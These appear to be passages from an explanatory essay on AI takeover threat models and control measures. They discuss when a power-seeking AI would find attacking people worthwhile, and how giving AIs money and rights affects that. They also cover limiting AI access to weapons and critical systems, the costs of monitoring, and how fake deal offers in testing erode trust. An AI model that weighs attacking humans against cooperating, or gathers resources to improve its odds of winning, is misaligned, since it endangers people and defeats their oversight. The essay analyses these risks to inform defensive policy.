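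Suppose people instead give the AI money and legal rights. Its situation is now worth 50 and its chance of success rises to 30%, so it has even less reason to attack than at first. But if it invests the money and its chance later reaches 60%, attacking becomes worthwhile. Giving AIs resources therefore makes people safer only while cooperating is worth more to the AI than its chance of winning.

It would be better to change one side of the comparison without changing the other. People could reduce an AI's chance of success by limiting its access to weapons and critical systems, without threatening to delete it. They could also reward it with something it valued but could not easily use to gain power, such as a promise to run it again later. Such a reward would be hard to find for an AI that wanted as many resources as possible, since anything it valued might also help it fight.

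Even careful monitoring has drawbacks. It added about 20% to OpenAI's computing requirements (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and OpenAI accepts that its checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. Competitors that monitored less could work faster. Keeping enough trained people to run a hospital or power station without AI would also raise costs, but it would reduce dependence on AI and make people harder to defeat, without giving AIs a new reason to fight.

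Testing models with fake offers can also make real deals harder, because a model that knows about the fake offers may not believe a real one. To get models to trust its offers, a developer might have to promise never to make fake ones, which would rule out one way to learn which models would accept a deal.
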